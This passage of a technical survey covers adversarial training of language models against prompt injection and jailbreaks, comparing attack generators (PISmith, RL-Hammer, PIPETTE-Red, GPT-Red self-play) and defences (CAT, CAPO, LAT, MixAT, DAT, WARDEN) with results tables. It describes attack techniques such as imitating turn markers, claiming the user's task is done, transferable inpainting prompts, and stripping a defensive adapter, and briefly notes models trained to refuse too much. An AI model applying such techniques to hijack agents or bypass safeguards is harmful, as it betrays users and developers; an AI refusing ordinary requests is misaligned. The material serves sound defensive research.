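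The researchers then trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on the two collections and tested them on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark covering banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. They attacked each model with TAP, genetic search and ChatInject, a set of pre-written attacks that imitate the markers between turns of a conversation. None of the three had supplied training data. They took the highest of the three attack success rates as each model's worst case.

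After reinforcement learning on PISmith's larger collection, the worst case was 47.5%, or 19 of 40 tasks hijacked. For RL-Hammer's smaller collection it was 27.5%, or 11 tasks. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to copy the actions it took when no attack was present. The table also includes the attacks from their own tool, PIPETTE-Red:

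| Model and training method | RL-Hammer attacks | PISmith attacks | PIPETTE-Red attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's data gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but most of the evidence comes from the first row. Each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the gaps in the other rows are only one or two tasks. Even the first row's gap, 19 tasks against 11, gives a p-value of roughly 0.1 in a standard test that treats the two sets of results as independent. The comparison is good evidence that a larger collection does not always give a better defence, but weaker evidence that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

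#### Counting techniques instead of attacks

He and colleagues suspect that both tools kept rewording a few techniques, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished or presenting the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's own task list. Two attacks can share almost no words and still use the same technique, so a measure of wording will count them as different.

To measure techniques, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack misled the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They converted each description into a list of numbers and searched for 32 basic techniques that could be combined to reproduce all the descriptions:

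$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\frac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

X holds the descriptions, D holds the basic techniques, and Γ holds the weight of each technique in each description. The first term is the error in reproducing the descriptions. The second term grows with the total size of the weights. This pushes most of them to zero, so each description uses only a few techniques. The constant α balances the two terms.

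For each new attack, the system looks up the closest known techniques, and another language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully those techniques explain the attack. Rescaling the rating gives an explainability score E between 0 and 1. The researchers used this score to measure how well each tool's collection covered the unseen ChatInject attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two of nine checks. Both tools kept collecting attacks without covering many more of the techniques in ChatInject.

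PIPETTE-Red adds a reward for new techniques:

$$r_{\text{new}}=s\,(1-E)$$

Here s is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. A success that the known techniques fully explain earns nothing extra, a success with an E of 0.2 earns 0.8, and a failed attack earns nothing, however original it is. The system updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker gets no extra reward for returning to an earlier technique. On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red collected 8,299 successful attacks and reached a coverage score of about 0.60.

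Training on these attacks gave the lowest worst case in all four settings, but the new reward may not explain the whole improvement. PIPETTE-Red worked on 12 tasks per training step and the other tools on four, so it returned to each practice task about five times on average, compared with less than twice for the others. A fairer test would run PIPETTE-Red with the same sampling and the new reward switched off. He and colleagues acknowledge the difference in sampling and do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences. They also have not compared the coverage-rating model's scores with human judgement.

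Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask vendors how many distinct techniques their tests covered rather than how many attacks succeeded.

#### Results of the full system

The full PIPETTE system also changes how the agent trains. Before each action, the agent learns to check whether the material it has just read contains an instruction, and whether its next step serves the user's request. A further reward applies to individual tokens. For each token y that the agent writes, the system compares the token's probability under two private hints:

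$$r_{\text{token}}(y)=\log\frac{P(y\mid\text{hint to ignore the injection})}{P(y\mid\text{hint to obey the injection})}$$

The reward is positive for tokens that are more likely when the agent is given a hint to ignore the injection. Unlike a single reward at the end, this identifies where a long series of actions went wrong. The agent receives no hints after training.

The researchers tested the full system with TAP and genetic search on three models. OpenAI had already trained one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, with a defence called Instruction Hierarchy, which teaches a model to put trusted instructions first. Genetic search was the stronger attack on all three models:

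| Model | Hijacked without a trained defence | With an earlier trained defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not tested | 92.5% (Instruction Hierarchy) | 10.0% |

For Qwen3-4B, the model from the original contest, He and colleagues report results for the full system only against pre-written attacks. These attacks succeeded 0.48% of the time on average, compared with 33.29% before training.

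PIPETTE mostly preserved ordinary performance. On 97 tasks without attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 60 before training and 63 after, while Llama-8B completed 39 before and 40 after. Supervised fine-tuning on the same attacks reduced Llama-8B's total to 29. PIPETTE was less successful at preserving Qwen3.6-27B's performance under attack. With TAP, the share of user tasks completed fell from 97.5% to 87.5%.

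These rates do not estimate how often attacks would succeed in normal use, because the researchers chose 40 tasks on which pre-written attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. They also favoured tasks where the agent had finished the user's work. Testing all 420 available tasks could have taken 209,160 agent runs for each model and defence. The selection makes the test hard for Qwen3-4B but not necessarily for other models. Llama-8B was fairly resistant to attacks on these tasks from the start.

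The attackers were also weaker than the threat model allowed. Under the threat model, the attacker knows how the defence works, but in the tests a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks using standard instructions that did not mention PIPETTE's checks. An attacker who knew about the checks could try to make the injected task look like part of the user's request. None of the tasks involved medicine or research, so a developer of a scientific system would need to repeat the experiment with suitable tasks.

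### Static and dynamic attack sets

Developers make a *static* attack set once, against the original model, and reuse it throughout training. PIPETTE's set is large and varied but still static, because PIPETTE-Red attacks a frozen copy of the model before the defensive training begins. *MIXAT* also tested static attacks. Developers regenerate a *dynamic* set as the model changes, which is closer to the min-max objective, where the inner search always attacks the current weights.

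A static set of attacks is cheaper and lets developers compare training methods on identical data, but it can go out of date. Wen and colleagues trained an attacker that succeeded against GPT-5-mini 92% of the time and never against GPT-5. In examples from *Heads of Security* (2026), an attacker trained against one defence wrote long attacks that repeated the request, while an attacker trained against another wrote shorter ones that claimed permission already existed. If weaknesses differ between models, training may also give a single model new ones, which attacks made beforehand would not reveal.

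Remaking the attacks brings back the problem of rare successes. He and colleagues left further rounds to future work, partly because an attacker starting from scratch might succeed too rarely against the hardened agent to learn anything.

#### Self-play

Self-play trains the attacker and the defender together, so the attacker starts learning while the defender is still easy to beat. Wallace and colleagues used it to create GPT-Red. In each round, the system picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attack and a place to insert it. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits one. If the attack is valid, the defender continues the task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task. Training then updates both models' weights.

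In a controlled experiment with a smaller GPT-5 model, defenders trained this way improved faster and became more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker, even when that attacker could test its drafts. The co-trained attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist a technique, then recovered as the attacker found another. The attacker began with simple commands to disregard earlier instructions and later produced more elaborate attacks, such as text imitating the defender's reasoning.

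In self-play against one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different strengths reduced this, because no single trick worked against all of them. PIPETTE uses a reward to get the same effect, which is probably more practical for a team with only one model. GPT-Red's training took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

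OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the trained model in the competition scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, though the two models differ in many ways besides this training. On whole datasets and kinds of task left out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, so the protection only partly carried over. GPT-Red also wrote many of the test attacks.

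The effect on ordinary performance is less clear. The main text of *GPT-Red* gives no figures for it, although Yin and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI that there was no measurable loss in general capability. A hospital or laboratory would need its own figures for accuracy on its tasks and for how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

### Choosing a source

Many teams will need more than one source of attacks. The reinforcement-learning attackers described above search for text that makes an agent carry out a chosen task. They would not produce the altered doses and missing warnings in Gorenshtein and colleagues' guidelines, because those changes give the agent no instruction. Specialists can write such cases, and a program can then vary them.

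| Source | Access needed | Budget | Suitable threat model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | Output scores | Hundreds of short queries per example | Typing errors and loose wording | New arguments and planted instructions |
| Gradient-guided token search | Model weights | Many model runs per example | Attackers who have the weights | Tool-using agents and models with secret weights |
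| Rewriting by another model | Repeated queries and a judge model | Up to about 250 agent runs per task | A patient outsider with one target | Too costly for thousands of examples |
| Human attackers | Repeated queries | Paid time, with specialists for medical text | New kinds of attack and subtle factual changes | Small datasets |
| Attacker trained on a frozen model | Repeated queries and an automatic test of success | 16,000 to 99,000 attacks in the studies above | Planted instructions across many tasks | Repeated techniques and weaknesses that appear later |
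| Self-play | Control over the training of both models | Up to that of a production model's reinforcement learning | Attackers who adapt to each new version | Failures that the automatic test cannot recognise |

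## Training against perturbed embeddings and hidden states

Searching for new text attacks throughout training takes more compute than most teams have. Continuous attacks need much less because they do not produce text. They shift a prompt's embeddings, or the model's hidden states, in whichever direction makes a harmful answer more likely, and the model then trains on the shifted values. Researchers have used this training on generative models mainly to prevent jailbreaks.

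### Why searching over text is slow

An attacker who can add 20 tokens to a prompt, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, has about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes to choose from. GCG, the gradient-guided token search, tries only a tiny fraction of them, but it must run the model on each candidate prompt. In the tests in *MIXAT*, GCG ran for 500 steps with a search width of 512, or about 256,000 candidates per attack. The researchers estimated that attacking a single model with 240 harmful requests would take six days on one A100, a data-centre processor.

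R2D2, a 2024 method that trains models on GCG suffixes, reduces this work by improving old suffixes a little at a time. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, compared its cost with that of their own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT):

| | R2D2 (text) | CAT (embeddings) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forward passes per attack | 2,565 | 10 |
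| Backward passes per attack | 5 | 10 |
| Time for one weight update | 1,568 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Examples per update | 256 | 64 |

R2D2 takes about 6.1 seconds per example, roughly 120 times as long as CAT, which takes 0.05 seconds. For a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues claim a 299-fold reduction in computation. That matches their figures for a variant of CAT, but their figures for CAT itself imply a reduction of about 700-fold.

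The difference comes from how each search uses the gradient. A search over text can use it only to pick tokens that might be worth trying. In a search over embeddings, one backward pass gives a direction for every number in every token's embedding, and the attack can move all of them at once. CAT takes ten steps of projected gradient descent, the method Mądry and colleagues used on images, and limits the length of each token's shift to ε. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's token embeddings.

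Nobody could type the shifted embeddings, so CAT is useful only if a model that resists them also resists attacks written in real text, and this has to be tested.

### One training step by hand

A linear classifier with two input numbers is small enough to show a complete step. Its weights are w = (2, −1), its bias is b = −0.3, and the input is x = (0.5, 0.2), whose true label is positive. The classifier multiplies, adds, and answers "positive" if the score s is above zero:

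$$s = w\cdot x+b = 2(0.5)-1(0.2)-0.3 = 0.5$$

The answer is correct. The logistic loss for a positive example is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.474 here and approaches zero as the score rises.

The attacker may move the input by a distance of 0.2. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weights, whose length is √5, or 2.236. The worst shift is therefore:

$$\delta=-0.2\times\frac{(2,-1)}{2.236}=(-0.179,\;0.089)$$

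This moves the input to (0.321, 0.289). The score drops by 0.2 × 2.236 to 0.053, so the classifier is still right, but only barely, and the loss rises to 0.667.

Training now updates the weights on the shifted input. For logistic loss with a learning rate of 1, the update adds the input multiplied by 1/(1 + eˢ), which is 0.487:

$$w'=(2,-1)+0.487\,(0.321,\;0.289)=(2.156,\;-0.859)$$

$$b'=-0.3+0.487=0.187$$

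The new classifier gives the original input a score of 1.09. Its weights have a length of 2.321, so the worst shift now lowers the score by 0.464, to 0.63. An ordinary training step, which uses the original input, would also have helped:

| | Score on the original input | Score after the worst shift |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| After an ordinary step | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| After an adversarial step | 1.09 | 0.63 |

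Most of the improvement comes from learning the example. The adversarial step adds a bit more because the shifted input has a higher loss and so produces a larger update. It also slightly narrows the gap between the two scores, from 0.475 to 0.464.

The direction that most increases a language model's loss changes as the input is perturbed, so the attack takes several small steps and may still miss the worst perturbation. The method also relies on the perturbed input keeping its original label, which is safer to assume for jailbreaks than for medical classification.

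### The three-part loss

The three-part loss that *MIXAT* sets out comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024 along with R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues kept the loss and replaced the text attack with shifted embeddings:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\underbrace{\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x_h)+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\log P_\theta(y_s\mid E(x_h)+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\;\underbrace{-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{ordinary behaviour}}$$

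The attacked prompt is now E(x_h) + δ, where E(x_h) is the sequence of token embeddings for a harmful request x_h, and δ contains one shift for each token's embedding. As before, ŷ is the harmful answer, y_s is the safe one, and y is a good answer to an ordinary prompt x. P_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to an answer. In CAT, the safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

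The attack uses the shift that makes one known harmful answer most likely. This differs from the original min-max formula, where the attack raises the same loss that training lowers. Xhonneux and colleagues leave to future work the alternative of using shifts that make the refusal less likely.

The toward term reaches its minimum of zero when the refusal has a probability of 1, but the away term has no lower limit. Its value is −4.6 when the harmful answer has a probability of 1% and −9.2 at 0.01%, so training could keep reducing an already negligible probability while damaging the model in other ways. Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to prevent this. Hu and colleagues later removed the cut-offs and found that robustness improved, but they also replaced the third term with one that penalises any change from the probabilities the original model gave to answers on ordinary prompts.

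CAPO, the variant of CAT, needs no ordinary data. It compares the model under attack with the original model, whose weights are θ₀:

$$m=\log\frac{P_\theta(y_s\mid E(x_h)+\delta)}{P_{\theta_0}(y_s\mid x_h)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x_h)+\delta)}{P_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x_h)}$$

The loss is (m − 1/(2β))², where β is a constant the developer sets. If β is 0.25, the loss is lowest when m is 2. At that point, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's probability is e², or about 7.4, times as high in the attacked model as it was in the original model without an attack. The loss rises again if m exceeds 2, so CAPO doesn't keep increasing the model's preference for the refusal indefinitely.

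### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues tested both methods on small open models, using 40 harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench. One attack was GCG. Another was PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request and learns from the target's replies. The attack success rates for two of the models show how uneven the protection was:

| Model | Attack | Before training | After CAT | After CAPO |
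|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 87.5% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 90% | 77.5% | 7.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | GCG | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | PAIR | 40% | 40% | 0% |

CAT trains on shifted embeddings that correspond to no text, yet it protected the models from real GCG suffixes. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that went through the same fine-tuning without the shifts gained no robustness, so the shifts were essential. But CAT barely helped against PAIR, which rewords the whole request instead of adding a string to it.

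The researchers also found a correlation of 0.99 between a Gemma model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that developers could use embedding attacks as a proxy for GCG because they take less compute. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was calculated from only four models. The PAIR results are a stronger reason for caution, since a model can do well on the proxy and still comply with a reworded request.

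Some of the weakness came from the training requests, most of which were commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". In informal conversations, the models trained by Xhonneux and colleagues and the R2D2 model refused commands but accepted the same requests when phrased politely, whether or not they were harmful, so training had partly taught them to refuse commands in general. Shifting a command's embeddings by 5% does not turn it into a polite question, so more of the same training might not fix this.

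### Perturbing hidden states

Each layer of a language model receives a list of numbers for every token and passes a new list, called a hidden state, to the next layer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts these hidden states instead of the embeddings, so the attack can act directly on what the earlier layers have computed about a request. As with perturbed embeddings, the outer step trains the model to give a safe answer despite the shift.

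Casper and colleagues published an early version of this training in 2024. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, its attack raised the ordinary training loss without aiming for a particular harmful output. They also report that the training sometimes helped models forget triggers that someone had planted in their training data. Sheshadri and colleagues published a targeted version the same year.

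The evidence for LAT depends heavily on which model is tested. In *MIXAT*, the researchers attacked a Llama3-8B model released by Sheshadri and colleagues' project. GCG failed on all 40 requests, but at least one of seven kinds of attack worked on 40% of them. When the researchers trained their own copy with the published code, that figure was 67.5%. They also tried two forms of LAT on Zephyr-7B, which started with much less safety training. With one, at least one attack still worked on 97.5% of requests. The other reduced this to 52.5% but badly damaged the model's ordinary abilities.

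Given these comparisons, a developer should not assume that the published results will carry over to a new model. The comparisons can't show whether hidden states are a better target than embeddings, because the methods also differ in their losses, data and length of training.

### Mixed adversarial training

CAT's weakness against rewording suggests starting from reworded requests. MixAT, the method proposed in *MIXAT*, does this by combining a discrete attack with a continuous one. It first replaces a harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase, using a published set of 40 persuasion strategies called PAP, and then shifts the paraphrase's embeddings. If R(x_h) is the set of paraphrases, the model trains against:

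$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{MixAT}}=\{E(x')+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x_h),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

For each batch, MixAT uses a paraphrase with a probability of 0.5 and the plain request otherwise. The researchers compared it with training on paraphrases alone and with a simpler mixture, in which some batches used paraphrases and others used shifted embeddings but none combined them. These are the attack success rates on Llama3-8B:

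| Training | Plain request | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one of seven |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 25% | 45% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| CAT | 0% | 30% | 70% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| LAT, released model | 2.5% | 22.5% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Paraphrases only | 22.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70% |
| Simpler mixture | 0% | 10% | 25% | 20% | 37.5% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0% | 0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 15% |

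Each method used alone mainly stopped attacks similar to those it trained on. CAT reduced GCG's success rate but left PAIR's unchanged, while training on paraphrases reduced PAIR's but not GCG's. PAP's zero success rate against MixAT is unsurprising, since MixAT trained on PAP paraphrases. MixAT's results against PAIR and GCG are more informative because it trained on neither attack.

The gap between MixAT and the simpler mixture is only five requests out of 40, too small to show which is better. But on Zephyr-7B, MixAT did better at eight of the nine proportions of paraphrases the researchers tried, often by a wide margin, so starting the embedding attack from a paraphrase does seem to help.

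The benefit varied between models. MixAT reduced the share of requests open to at least one attack from 100% to 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, but only to 52.5% on Mistral-7B, where GCG still succeeded 40% of the time. For Zephyr-7B, the text of *MIXAT* gives 12.5% and the results table gives 15%. This one-request difference has no practical importance, since three repeats of the attacks gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%.

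Chance had a much larger effect on partly protected models. Three PAIR runs against the same CAT model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests. A small test set can also make a strong defence look perfect. Five attacks, not including GCG, never succeeded against the MixAT version of Zephyr-7B on a set of 40 requests, but at least one of them succeeded on 6.7% of a set of 240.

#### Training costs

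Training Llama3-8B with MixAT took 1 hour 40 minutes on one H200 GPU and cost an estimated $8.30. LAT cost $7.10 on the same hardware. On three older A100 GPUs, MixAT cost $21.90 and CAT $32.30, but MixAT was cheaper only because it trained for 300 steps, compared with 760 for CAT. Each step took about 58 seconds with MixAT and 34 with CAT.

Adding even a few searches over text removes the advantage in time and cost. When GCG generated 10% of the training examples, using a fifth as many steps as in testing, training took 12 hours 50 minutes and cost $64.20. This cut GCG's success rate from 22.5% to 2.5%. GCG requires access to the model's weights, so a developer who expects attackers to have them may well find the extra $56 worth paying.

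#### Static attacks

MixAT computes its attacks on the current model throughout training. To test whether this matters, the researchers trained a version using only attacks computed on the original model. On Llama3-8B, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5% according to the paper's text, or 55% according to its results table. On Zephyr-7B, it rose to 25%.

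The static version of Llama3-8B answered 12.5% of harmful requests made without any attack, while the normal version answered none. This is probably because embedding shifts depend closely on the model's exact weights. Once training has changed the weights, an old shift no longer points in the most damaging direction, and the model trains against something close to random noise. Text attacks may lose their effectiveness more slowly, since PIPETTE's static set still produced a strong defence. There is little reason to reuse old continuous attacks, because generating a new one takes only ten steps.

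### Distributional adversarial training

MixAT still depends on one family of paraphrases. Hu and colleagues argue that this is a general fault of adversarial training. Its total error comes from failing to find the worst shift around each training prompt and from using training prompts that represent real requests poorly. Embedding attacks reduce the first source of error but barely reduce the second, so reworded or translated requests can still succeed.

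Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to produce a wider range of prompts. Most language models write text from left to right, so they can't easily produce a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text at any position, so Hu and colleagues give it a harmful answer and have it fill in prompts that might plausibly come before that answer. They call this inpainting, after the technique for restoring missing parts of images.

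For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, they sampled 1,000 prompts, ran them on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 that produced the most harmful responses. This gave 1,600 prompts. They then trained on these with embedding attacks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAT}}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y,\;x_h\sim P_{\text{diff}}(x\mid\hat y)}\Big[\max_\delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(E(x_h)+\delta,\;\hat y,\;y_s)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

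𝔼 is the average over harmful answers ŷ and the prompts that the diffusion model P_diff generated for them. L_adv combines the away and toward terms. L_KL, weighted by λ, penalizes changes to the model's answers to ordinary prompts. As in CAT, the attack in practice searches for the shift that makes the harmful answer most likely.

The researchers tested Llama3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Best-of-N makes many random changes to a request, such as altered capitals, and succeeds if any version works. The inpainting attack uses prompts from a diffusion model. Circuit breakers, an alternative to adversarial training, redirect the hidden states that harmful requests produce. The table gives the attack success rates:

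| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
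| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack worked on 18% of behaviours after DAT, compared with 75% after MixAT with GCG and 93% after CAT.

DAT's lead comes almost entirely from its results against the inpainting attack. On Llama3-8B, MixAT did slightly better against GCG and PAIR. The inpainting attack uses the same diffusion method that generated DAT's training prompts, so DAT trains models against this kind of attack and the other methods do not. Natural-sounding prompts from an independent source, such as requests that people wrote or translated, would be a fairer test of whether DAT closes the gap that Hu and colleagues describe.

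The inpainting results still count against the older methods. In MixAT's own tests of the version trained with some GCG, at least one attack worked on only 15% of requests. Inpainting alone worked on 77%, though on a different set of requests. It also does not need the target's weights. Hu and colleagues generated inpainting prompts for Llama3-8B and found that they worked on five other models far more often than GCG's suffixes did, so attackers could probably use them on models they have little access to.

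DAT needs embedding attacks as well as diffusion prompts. Training on diffusion prompts alone gave the best protection against inpainting, but Best-of-N attacks still succeeded 88% of the time. Adding embedding attacks reduced that rate to zero.

Two further experiments tested the choice of prompts. Raising the number of effective prompts for each behaviour from one to 16 reduced the inpainting attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. When the researchers instead trained on the 16 least effective prompts out of each 1,000, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. As with PIPETTE, the contents of the training set mattered more than its size.

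Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on how misleading the diffusion model's prompts can be:

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\eta$$

R_real is the average worst-case loss on real prompts, and R_diff is the same average on the diffusion model's prompts. M is the largest magnitude the loss can have. The distance η ranges from 0, when the two kinds of prompt are equally likely everywhere, to 1, when they never overlap. If M is 5 and η is 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 1. The bound makes the reasoning precise but does not guarantee safety, because the researchers have not measured η and the away term has no natural limit from which to set M. Selecting the 16 most effective prompts also changes the distribution, so the model trains on a different distribution from the one in the theorem.

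### Why shifts and short suffixes might protect against longer attacks

It is not obvious why practice against meaningless embeddings should help with real text, or why practice against short attacks should help with long ones. The main theoretical explanations study in-context learning, where a model picks up a rule from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The prompt is a list of N solved examples and one unsolved question:

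$$(x_1,y_1),\,(x_2,y_2),\,\ldots,\,(x_N,y_N),\,x_q$$

The model has to predict the answer to x_q. An attacker alters the last M examples, which stand for an adversarial suffix.

Fu, Ding and Wang (2025) studied suffix length in this setting. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that the suffix length a model is protected against grows with the square of the length used in training. If training on 10 tokens were enough for attacks of 100 tokens, training on 20 would be enough for about 400. The theory gives this growth rate but not the actual lengths for a particular model. If the relationship holds in practice, developers can save a great deal of computation by training on short suffixes.

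An informal explanation is that the model uses the same weights at every position, so training it to respond less to a few altered examples makes it respond less to every altered example, including those in a longer suffix. A longer suffix still has more total influence, so the protection eventually fails as the suffix grows.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, extended the analysis to embedding attacks. Their solution for the trained model has a simple form when each x is a single number with a variance of 1, the list of examples is long and the embedding weight stays at 1:

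$$\text{prediction}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon^2}\times\text{correct answer}$$

With no adversarial training, ε is 0 and the prediction is correct. When ε is 1, the model halves its response to the examples, so an attacker who alters them moves the prediction half as far. But predictions on unaltered prompts are also half as large as they should be, so in this simple case greater robustness reduces ordinary accuracy.

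For the general case, they prove an upper bound on the error R under attack:

$$R\le O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

Here ρ limits how far the attacker can move each example. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The O notation leaves out constant factors. A larger ε in training makes the first term smaller, which is how Fu and Wang explain why CAT works. The second term does not shrink because it has to allow for the error of a model that responds to nothing, so a developer cannot use the bound alone to choose ε.

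The proof covers a model far simpler than any chatbot, with a single attention layer that omits the usual nonlinear steps. The model learns linear rules from normally distributed numbers with no noise. Training starts from specially chosen weights and minimises an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss itself. The proof also requires that the embedding have no more dimensions than the input.

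The proof also simplifies the attack by letting the attacker change the inputs by continuous amounts, whereas a real attacker has to choose whole tokens. The bound therefore connects small shifts in embeddings to small shifts in inputs, but does not cover the step from shifted inputs to text. CAT's poor results against PAIR suggest that the protection often fails at this step.

#### A method based on the bound

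The bound is lower when the embedding matrix stretches all directions by similar amounts. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty to CAT for the spread of the singular values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

Here σ̄ is the mean singular value and β is the weight of the penalty. On Llama-2-7B, the new method reduced GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% and PAIR's from 13.4% to 4.6%, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. On Vicuna-7B, ordinary answers improved greatly, but PAIR's success rate rose from 7.8% to 16%. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary answers got worse, and the model became more vulnerable to one of the six attacks but slightly less vulnerable to two others.

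These results give only weak support to the theory. Fu and Wang gave the safety terms a weight of 0.1 in the new method and 0.5 in ordinary CAT, so Vicuna-7B may have given better answers simply because its safety training was weaker. Changing β from 0.2 to 1 also had no consistent effect. A comparison with both weights at 0.1 would isolate the penalty's effect.

### Reweighting and low-rank adapters

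The methods so far average the loss over all attacks in a batch, so a few successful attacks can disappear among many failures. WARDEN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, gives more weight to attacks with a high loss. The weight of attack i, with loss Lᵢ, is:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

The constant τ controls how uneven the weights are. Suppose three attacks have losses of 1, 1 and 3. The third attack receives 38% of the weight when τ is 10, which is close to an equal share, and 79% when τ is 1. WARDEN can recalculate τ for each batch, which worked better than keeping it fixed.

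The method helped most where the original defence was weak. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO and from 10% to about 6% for CAT. For MixAT on Llama3-8B, the average fell from 3.1% to 1.3%, but that means GCG succeeded on two requests out of 40 instead of five. The four attacks don't include any like PAIR, in which a language model rewords the request in response to refusals, so the comparison doesn't test CAT's main weakness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting can't add kinds of attack that are missing from the training data.

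WARDEN could also make labelling errors more harmful. A model that predicts the right answer has a high loss on a mislabelled example, so WARDEN would give that example extra weight. Automatic edits to medical text often change the right answer, so experts should check the examples with the highest weights before training on them.

Most of these experiments change only a small part of the model. A low-rank adapter leaves an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

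$$W=W_0+\lambda AB$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Xhonneux and colleagues put low-rank adapters on models whose weights they had compressed to four bits, and *MIXAT* did the same. In 2026, Fu and Wang used them on the embedding layer and on two of the matrices in each attention layer.

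The multiplier λ lets developers adjust the strength of the defence after training. *MIXAT* varied it from 0 to 1.5 on Zephyr-7B. Values from 0.5 to 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of ordinary ability, while values above 1 made the model refuse too much. A hospital could test different values on its own questions and choose one without retraining the model. An attacker who obtains the adapter as a separate file can also restore the undefended model by setting λ to zero.

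## Training models to ignore instructions planted in documents

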